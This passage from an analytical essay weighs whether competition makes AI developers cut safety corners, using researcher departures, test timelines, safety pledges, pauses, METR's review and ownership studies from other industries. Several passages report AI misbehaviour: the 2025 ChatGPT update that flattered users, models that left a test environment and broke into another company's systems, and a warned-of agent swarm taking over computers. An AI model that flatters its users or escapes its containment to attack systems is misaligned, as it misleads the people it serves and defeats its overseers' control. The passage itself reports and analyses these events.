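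These departures fit the example better than the founders' departures do, because the people who left had the job of worrying about the danger. OpenAI also disbanded the Superalignment team after its leaders left, so it lost a group that could argue for safety together. That is a bigger change than a small drop in the average researcher's concern.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, left because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to manage extremely capable AI, according to NDTV. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have restricted what he could say. Such agreements make the number of public complaints an unreliable measure of how many people left because they were worried. OpenAI had made departing employees' shares conditional on signing, but after this became public in 2024, it said it would drop the condition and would not take back anyone's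 vested shares.

Loss of trust may explain more departures than growing fear does. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises a *New York* magazine article about eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They knew about the dangers when they joined, and some joined because of them, but they later lost confidence in the companies and their leaders. Others objected to military work or thought they could study unemployment better from outside. If it is mainly people who distrust their leaders who leave, those who stay may be just as frightened but believe their leaders are the best people to handle the danger.

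### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked on making models more capable, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In his announcement he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he had moved to Anthropic for its safety work and found that work sincere, but had concluded that no company could develop such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

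He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected it to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His complaint was therefore about pressure that would push any leader the same way, and he did not say that callous people ran the company. Anthropic had announced measures meant to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

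Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend), agreed with much of what the researcher who quit had said, but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His decision to stay is evidence against the idea that only unworried people remain, and is consistent with the numerical example, in which 69 worried researchers are still there after three years.

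Coxon may have had more influence by leaving than he would have had by staying. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to the dangers of AI surged in the days after his announcement, although chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. One of those calls came from Amodei, whose essay the Los Angeles Times describes as a response to Coxon. One resignation can draw this much attention partly because it is unusual, so the next few may achieve less.

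### Where the leavers go

People who leave an AI company because they worry about AI's risks may join or start a more cautious rival. Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024, and Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Moves like these can leave as many worried people in the industry as before, but concentrated in fewer companies, where they may have enough influence to set policy. Others don't go to another AI developer. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, and former employees set up AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies independently.

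A new rival can also make the race more dangerous. In the hypothetical race between two labs, the chance of disaster was 10% when both went fast and 8.4% when one was careful. People who leave a company and persuade one of two fast labs to be careful therefore reduce the danger slightly. But if they leave a careful lab that had no rival, where the chance was 2%, and start a rival, the first lab may respond by going fast. The chance then rises to 8.4%, even though the new lab is careful.

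OpenAI was already competing with Google when Anthropic's founders left it, so they added a strong competitor to an existing race. Whether this has made AI safer depends on whether Anthropic has improved its rivals' safety practices more than it has pushed them to move faster, and the departures alone are not enough to tell.

### Wealth after Anthropic's listing

Shares give people a reason to stay. Anthropic's employees must work there for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left two months too early to receive any. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept some financial interest in AI. A colleague with more at stake could lose millions by leaving.

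Anthropic's listing made these sums much larger. Bond reports in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* that each of the seven founders sold shares worth about $280 million and kept a stake worth about $23 billion. NPR, which receives money from Anthropic, puts the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, but if the total includes the founders' stakes, the average for everyone else is about $13 million. Early employees probably own far more than recent ones.

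As the shares began trading, Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that holdings of this size could influence how staff approach safety decisions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell also predicted then that the new wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company. Amodei said the listing had strengthened Anthropic's finances and, as a result, its resolve "to do the right thing".

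The Los Angeles Times points out that the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is voluntary. If a long safety delay cut the share price by 20%, a founder's $23 billion stake would lose $4.6 billion. If he kept his pledge, charities would bear about $3.7 billion of that loss and he would bear about $0.9 billion. He would still have about $3.7 billion for himself, so the loss would hardly change his life.

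The charities' loss might trouble him more. If he expects the donations to save many lives, his concern for strangers gives him a reason to avoid the delay and protect the share price. The pledge therefore weakens his selfish motive to hurry but can add an altruistic one. An employee with $13 million in shares would lose $2.6 million from the same delay, and she might notice that loss more than the founder would notice losing $0.9 billion.

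Wealth can also make it easier to object. Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, which would give someone with $13 million in shares about $1.3 million before tax. A researcher who has sold enough shares to support her family can resign without fearing for her income. If many worried employees have been waiting for that security, Anthropic could lose more of them in the years after its listing than it did before.

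## What AI developers have done under commercial pressure

Competition has clearly changed what AI developers promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safety rules depend on what rivals do. Its effect on their decisions is harder to show. People who tested OpenAI's models have said that the company shortened their testing time to keep up with rivals. But in 2026 OpenAI halted much of its development work for two weeks, and Anthropic held back a powerful model and refused a government customer's terms. Most of the cautious decisions came when the company was ahead or had just failed in public.

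### What would count as evidence

A company may release a model quickly because it is reacting to rivals or because its managers think the model is safe. One sign of pressure is that the company's choices changed when competition did. If it tested its models for months when it had few rivals and for days once it had many, competition is a likely cause of the change, although its testing tools may also have improved.

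Another sign is a document or statement that gives the reason for a decision. A private memo is better evidence than an interview, because blaming rivals sounds more respectable in public than admitting to wanting the money.

A company may also write a rule about what it will do if a rival acts first. Such a rule shows that managers expect competition to matter, but it doesn't show that they have ever applied the rule.

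Similarly, a cautious choice only counts against the idea that profit determines everything if the company gave something up by making it and could have chosen otherwise.

### Shorter safety tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI invited staff to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. The company replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, and OpenAI may have chosen the date to upstage Google, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

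In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had reduced the time testers had to evaluate its models before release. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with the later model o3. The newspaper, which spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests.

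As a hypothetical example, suppose testers take two months on average to find a dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day. They would find it about 95% of the time in six months, but only about 11% in one week. Automated tests would have to work about 26 times as fast to make one week as good as six months.

These reports are moderately good evidence that competition shortened testing. Testing time fell as the number of strong competitors grew, and insiders gave competition as the reason. But the insiders were anonymous and may not have known why executives chose the release dates. Also, a model that differs only slightly from the last one may need less testing.

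### Rules that refer to rivals

An April 2025 revision to OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that relaxing its rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce any change to its rules and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

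There is a reasonable case for this clause, since OpenAI protects few people by withholding dangerous help that anyone can already get from a rival's model. But the least careful company can then influence everyone's standards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 90 out of 100 and a rival released a model with safeguards rated 40, OpenAI could in principle drop to 41 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk may prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

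The clause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safeguards, but it would be evidence of an actual effect only if OpenAI had used it.

Anthropic's change is more revealing because the company explained it. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic will now pause only if it leads the field and there is a material risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that competition had made the old promise untenable. Anthropic's reasoning was that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and the world would be no safer.

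Kaplan treats AI development as a race, in which one careful lab among fast ones reduces the danger only slightly. But the new rule limits how long any pause can last. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead and pauses while its nearest rival continues at the same speed. After two months the rival catches up, and Anthropic no longer meets the condition for pausing because it has lost its lead. If every developer had the same rule, only the leader would have to pause.

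This is the best evidence that competition changed a developer's policy, because it includes both a rule that depends on rivals and a senior executive's explanation. It does not show that competition changed a decision about a particular model, which would require identifying a model that the old pledge would have stopped but the new rule allowed. The old pledge may also have offered less protection than it seemed to, if Anthropic would have abandoned it as soon as keeping it became expensive.

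### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It said that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

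OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is weak evidence about competition, because OpenAI did not mention rivals in its explanation and a monopoly could also have trained its model to please users. It is better evidence that a company can mistake customers' approval for their welfare. It also weakens the argument that customers will reward safe products, since some of the customers the model flattered preferred it that way. However, the complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update quickly.

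### Caution with a price

#### Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos after finding that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public. NPR reports that the original Mythos remained available only to selected partners.

Delaying a new model is expensive for a company that depends on new products. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. thezvi puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If the share was the same that quarter, new models brought in about $4.5 billion a month. Many customers would have bought an older model during a delay, but losing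 even a fifth of the new-model revenue would have cost about $0.9 billion a month.

Anthropic therefore probably gave up some income voluntarily. The restriction may also have helped it commercially, since selected partners could still use the model, and misuse by criminals could have led to lawsuits and angry customers. The case is evidence against the idea that a developer always releases what it can sell, but it's weaker evidence that the company put strangers' safety ahead of its own long-run interest.

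#### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had supplied its models to American defence and intelligence agencies since November 2024 through Palantir, whose software the military uses for intelligence and targeting. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

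Courts have disagreed about that designation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that in August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

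Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. It gave up federal business and risked some private business too. Even so, its shares rose by more than 34% on their first day of trading, according to the Hindustan Times.

The refusal is good evidence that a company can turn down a powerful customer on principle. Nobody could know in February how far the government would go or how the courts would rule. But a ban on certain uses doesn't slow the development of new models, so we can learn little from the case about whether companies rush development. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor who worries about the judgment of AI companies' leaders, also questions how consistent the principle is, and asked NPR what part of Anthropic's work with Palantir was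 "AI for humanity".

#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped much of its development work for two weeks in August 2026, after its models left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* reports that the company used the pause to strengthen its defences. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

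If OpenAI had been two months ahead of its nearest rival, it would have given up about a quarter of its lead by pausing for two weeks. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing safety. According to ynet, he said that a private company could make decisions that did not necessarily serve the business or its shareholders, and that anyone who thought money would keep OpenAI from stopping did not understand the company.

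The pauses show that an AI developer can stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop for a danger nobody outside the company had noticed, because a company whose models have attacked another company has to reassure customers, governments and its own staff, and a pause helps it do that. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence, since the public had not yet seen the model fail.

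### Calls to slow down

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed outside evaluators who would work inside each company with nearly the access of employees, coordination between leading developers in democracies, and an international effort that would include China. He warned that within six to 12 months a more advanced swarm of AI agents might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

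Employees made a similar appeal in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Inc. Russia counted 1,178 signatures from staff at leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow development of the most advanced systems if that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported this request, which was more modest than a call for an immediate slowdown.

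The letter is evidence that many people in the industry feel unable to solve the problem inside their own company. But signing requires little sacrifice, particularly when an employer approves, and the signatories kept building AI.

In thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will bring in evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic told investors its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less restricted rivals. Thezvi adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

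Altman criticised this kind of position a few days after the essay. According to Financial Express' *‘Trust us’*, he complained, without naming anyone, about companies that say they will slow down or behave responsibly only if others do. Yet his own company's April 2025 clause had made its safeguards partly conditional on rivals' behaviour.

A lab's offer to slow down if its rival does is hard to interpret. In the earlier example of two labs, a lab with a middling fear of disaster does best by copying its rival, so it would make this offer sincerely. A lab that never wanted to slow down could make the same offer, expecting the other to refuse. Outsiders can tell the two apart only if the rival slows down and they can see what the lab does next.

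Developers cannot easily see how cautious their rivals are at present. In November 2026, when an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He called the "race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing. Without this information, even leaders who want to match their rivals' caution may assume their rivals are not being careful, and hurry.

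OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are working on a partial remedy, a self-regulatory body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They modelled it on the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and plan to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would shield the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors.

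The suspicion is reasonable, since a developer with a leading model would gain if rules to slow AI development prevented others from catching up. Altman acknowledged that some people might be using real dangers, deliberately or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few companies. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, objected that companies that really wanted to slow down could do so without asking permission.

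Sacks is right that nobody is stopping the companies from slowing down. But in a race like the two-lab example, a company can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down first.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

Anthropic was speeding up its work while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

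The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many capability tests. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 times was lower because it left out unreleased models. The tests cover tasks that are easy to check, so the index may overstate progress on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger.

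METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that number very uncertain. If the 80% applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

This finding is weaker evidence of recklessness than it first appears, because METR measured how quickly the models improved, and a company with better research tools can move faster without skipping tests. METR's estimate also cannot show whether Amodei's essay changed Anthropic's pace, because the essay appeared only about six weeks before the end of the year that METR studied. If Anthropic had been progressing at 2.03 times its old pace until then and had returned to the old pace the next day, the average for the whole year would still be about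 1.9 times the old pace.

Amodei's idea of pacing also allows for acceleration. According to the Los Angeles Times, he told CNBC that a driver who used to travel at 60 miles an hour can now reach 200, and that Anthropic might choose 90 and use the rest of its capacity to build the model in the right way. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic is holding back without knowing how fast it could go, and METR's estimate doesn't provide that.

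Faster progress can make safety harder. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. If models improve twice as fast but tests take just as long, the company must either spend a larger share of each development cycle waiting for tests or test less.

METR also questioned Anthropic's accounts of its own risks and progress. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also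 said that the public version of the August report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

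His explanation is direct evidence that competition affects a developer's openness. The motive can be hard to judge, because keeping a research method secret protects Anthropic's lead and may also slow the race. On the other hand, Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion two weeks before the company's shares began trading, when a company interested only in its share price would have had reason to wait.

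### Whether caution depends on leading or failing

A rival explanation fits much of this record. Perhaps developers are careful when being ahead of competitors allows it, or when a public failure forces them to appear careful. The table applies this explanation to the main cases.

| Decision | Was the company ahead? | Had there been a recent public failure? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rushes tests of GPT-4o, May 2024 | At or near the front | No |
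| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | Probably | No |
| OpenAI halts much of its work, August 2026 | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training again and shelves a model, September 2026 | Unclear | Yes |

The Mythos case is the clearest support for the idea that labs in the lead can risk waiting. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, noted that Anthropic felt it was "leading the pack" when it held the model back. The two-lab example shows the same effect. Hurrying raised a lab's chance of beating a careful rival from 50% to 80%, but it adds only 10 points for a lab far enough ahead to win 70% of the time when both are careful. For that lab, hurrying stops being worthwhile once it expects to lose more than 156 in a disaster, rather than 469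 for evenly matched labs. The labs in the example stood to lose 300, so against a careful rival the leading lab would be careful even if its chief executive cared nothing for strangers.

But OpenAI rushed GPT-4o despite its lead, and neither a lead nor a failure obviously explains why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Amodei's essay calling for everyone to slow down also fits the theory poorly. Thezvi thinks Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI that quarter, which would mean it had less of a lead to protect and more to gain from a slower rival. However, the essay also followed Jacob Coxon's resignation and several incidents involving AI agents, so public failure could still explain its timing.

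If developers are cautious only while they lead, their caution will be brief. TechCentral.ie reports that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average. Caution prompted by a failure comes too late for the people the failure harmed, and it may fade as the public forgets.

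The pattern could also be luck. If a typical developer spends two-thirds of its time either ahead or recovering from a public failure, four unrelated cautious decisions would have about a 20% chance of all falling in those periods. The four decisions here are the restriction of Mythos, OpenAI's two pauses and its shelved model. OpenAI made the last three within two months, so together the four amount to fewer than four independent tests.

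### Scores that compare developers

Two independent projects grade AI developers against each other. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes one of them, the AI Safety Index. The institute's staff collect public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

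In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, had grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

All of these companies face strong competition, so competition alone cannot explain why their grades differ so much. Their leaders, rules or resources must matter too, which gives some support to premise 3, that different leaders in the same post make different choices. The experts' low opinion of every company's plans could reflect a shared pressure or a problem that nobody knows how to solve. The grades also depend on the experts' judgment and on what companies disclose, so a company with a good communications team may get a better grade than it deserves.

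The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives AI companies a point for each of 100 items of information they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

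The fall is consistent with McCandlish's point that openness helps rivals, but the researchers had revised the items and the group of companies had changed, so some of the fall may come from those changes rather than from companies disclosing less. Transparency also doesn't guarantee safety, since a company could publish every detail of a dangerous model, which would help both critics and imitators. Both editions came out before the decisions of 2026, so they can't show whether the pauses or the weaker pledge changed how careful the companies are.

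### What so few companies can show

About half a dozen competing American companies build the most capable models. No similar developer is without rivals, so nobody can observe how long OpenAI would test its models without competition. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's own past. It had fewer strong competitors when it tested GPT-4 for six months, but its tools, staff, products and finances have all changed since then.

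With so few companies, even an ideal experiment could barely show whether competition affects how careful AI developers are. Suppose a researcher could choose three of six developers at random and protect them from competition for a year. If competition had no effect, the three protected companies would still be the three most careful in 1 out of 20 such experiments. The strongest possible result would therefore only just reach the usual standard for statistical significance. Real companies are also harder to compare because they copy one another, hire one another's staff and react to the same news.

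This leaves it unclear how much competition shortened OpenAI's tests. On the published evidence, automation might have cut them from six months to two months even without rivals, in which case competition explains only part of the fall. It is also possible that the tests would have stayed at six months without rivals, and that competition explains the whole fall.

Both companies have made bold and cautious decisions under the same leader. Altman ran OpenAI when it rushed the tests of GPT-4o and when it stopped much of its work in August 2026. Amodei ran Anthropic when it dropped its pledge to pause and when it restricted Mythos two months later. Neither man's capacity for empathy is likely to have changed much between those decisions, so something else must explain most of the difference. Another leader might still have stopped sooner or tested for longer in the same circumstances, but this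 can't be checked because no company has had two chief executives face the same decision.

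## How public and non-profit developers compare

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have decided without the profit motive, but in some other industries private, public and non-profit owners do the same work under the same rules. No kind of owner has a consistently better record there. For-profit owners tend to do harm when customers cannot judge quality or go elsewhere, and public owners when regulators hesitate to punish them. Public and non-profit AI developers are more open than most companies, but nearly all of them work well behind the leading models, so few have had to choose between safety and staying ahead. Governments have also raced each other to develop dangerous technologies with no shareholders involved.

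### Pollution by public and private plants

American environmental law sets the same limits for a power plant or a water utility whether a company or a city owns it. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) used this to compare public and private owners of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals subject to the Clean Air Act, and 4,277 large water utilities subject to the Safe Drinking Water Act. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The comparison adjusted for each facility's size, past record and U.S. state, and for local income and unemployment.

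Public owners broke the law more often. According to the researchers' summary for LSE, public power plants and hospitals were 20% more likely to commit the most serious type of air violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations, such as too much of a contaminant in the water, and were 29% more likely to commit monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples on time. The gap in health violations is small in absolute terms, at about one extra violation every 50 years, while the gap in monitoring violations is about one every five or six years.

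Regulators were also gentler with public offenders. Public plants and hospitals that broke the air law were 20% less likely to pay a fine, although they were only 1% less likely to be punished in some way.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute both results to incentives. A private company can often pass the cost of new filters to its customers, while the manager of a city water utility has to persuade politicians to raise prices. A regulator can threaten to close a company, but it can hardly close the US Navy, and a fine on a city falls on the public that the regulator is supposed to protect. Legislators may also protect public bodies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court over a dam that violated the Endangered Species Act, and Congress then exempted the dam.

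None of this requires callous managers, so the study is evidence that constraints shape the behaviour of public bodies too. However, governments did not acquire their plants at random. They often provide services that companies avoid because the work is difficult or the customers are poor, and adjusting for local income only partly corrects for this. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said that privatisation could be one solution but could also reduce accountability. He suggested stronger incentives and more help for public agencies as alternatives.

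### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would spend less on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in the safety records of the sold reactors with changes at the other reactors over the same period, and found that safety had improved at the sold reactors.

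In an earlier version of the study, in her dissertation *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), Hausman estimated that the sold reactors had 17% fewer unplanned power changes, 46% fewer fires and 35% fewer serious enforcement actions. Workers' average exposure to radiation fell by 18%. Accidents are rare, so her estimates for them are imprecise, but she could rule out even a moderate increase. The sold reactors also ran more of the time, which should have created more opportunities for accidents.

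The sellers were mainly private companies too, so the study tests the effect of exposure to the market rather than of private ownership. Before the sales, regulators set prices that covered a utility's costs, and customers might pay for a shutdown. Afterwards, the owner bore the loss. If a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and earns $30 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, each day of shutdown costs its owner $720,000. An owner who cares only about money therefore has good reason to prevent the small faults that cause shutdowns.

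In a summary of her work, Hausman (2014) warns that the profit motive improves safety only if a strict regulator can close an unsafe nuclear plant. Even then, it may fail at a plant that is about to close for good, because the owner has little future income to protect. Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly. The owner's liability for one is also limited, so the profit motive may prevent fires but still leave too little protection against a meltdown.

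### Nursing homes and hospitals

Profit had a much worse effect in American nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies, often with borrowed money, to resell them at a profit. The data cover 4.2 million short-stay patients in about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of these homes in 128 deals.

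In a simple before-and-after comparison with other homes, the share of patients who died during their stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the homes took in healthier patients after a sale, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this using distance, because people usually choose a nearby home and their health has little to do with who owns the nearest one. With this correction, deaths rose by 11%. If about 15% of patients would have died anyway, as the first two figures imply, this is roughly one extra death for every 60 patients.

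Nursing assistants, who give most of the daily care, spent 3% less time with each patient after a sale. Homes increased the hours of registered nurses, who provide more technical treatment, and the sickest patients seem to have been no worse off. The extra deaths were mostly among patients at lower risk.

All the homes in the study were for-profit, so the comparison shows what happens when owners pursue profit harder, but not how a charity or a city would run a home. The researchers also cite Gandhi and colleagues, who found that private equity buyers increased nurse staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced little. If that is right, some of the blame belongs to weak competition rather than to markets.

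The results for hospitals depend on the method. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies comparing mortality rates* (2002) pooled 15 studies covering 38 million patients and found a 2% higher risk of death in for-profit hospitals than in private non-profit ones. If 5% of patients died in non-profit hospitals, that would mean one extra death per 1,000 patients in for-profit hospitals. *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care* (Eggleston, Shen and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 31 studies of patient outcomes and found that most showed no significant difference. Studies that accounted for patients' other illnesses tended to find none, while those that didn't tended to make for-profit hospitals look worse.

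Government hospitals did worse than private non-profit ones in most of the studies with national data. The gap shrank or disappeared when researchers used records of individual patients, so it may arise because government hospitals treat sicker people.

A before-and-after comparison avoids some of these problems. Goodair and Reeves (2024), in *The effect of health-care privatisation on the quality of care*, found 13 studies that followed health services in rich countries as private providers took over more of the work. Hospitals that moved from public to private ownership generally made more profit and employed fewer staff per patient. No study linked more privatisation to better health for patients, and several linked it to more deaths that good care could have prevented. But the studies of individual hospitals did not measure patients' health, and the studies that did mostly compared whole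 regions, which may have differed in other ways.

### Which industry AI resembles

In most of these cases, conduct was worst where the owner did not pay for the damage. When a reactor shuts down, its owner loses money that day. A frail nursing home patient may not notice that an assistant comes less often, and few who notice could easily move. Governments pay most of the bills, so poor care loses the home little money. In one of Goodair and Reeves's examples, English hospitals that outsourced their cleaning spent less on it and had more infections, probably because managers can see its price more easily than its quality.

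AI safety seems closer to nursing care than to electricity, because customers can't tell whether a developer tested its model properly for dangerous abilities, and many of the people the model could harm are not customers. If a regulator could withdraw an unsafe model from sale, AI would be closer to the nuclear case, because a failed test would immediately cost the developer money.

Transferring a developer to the state would remove the profit motive, but the state would then be responsible for policing itself. The pollution study suggests that this policing would be weaker, especially if the government believed it needed the laboratory for national security.

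### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019 because it wanted more money than donors would give. It raised about $130 million in donations in total, including $38 million from Elon Musk, but said in 2019 that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. The business's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

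In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to go further by making its business an ordinary public benefit corporation, with a separate non-profit doing charitable work. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the proposed non-profit had no explicit role in AI safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was already reviewing OpenAI's plans. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, in this case all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to do so.

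The two attorneys general allowed the change in October 2025, on conditions that include the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the safety committee's power to stop a release. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) adds several protections against a later retreat:

- The non-profit must approve any change to the business's mission and any sale of the business.
- It must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of mission or control.
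- The business must give the non-profit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- Within a year, a second director besides the safety committee's chair must serve only on the non-profit's board.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 seems to have met the last condition with about a month to spare.

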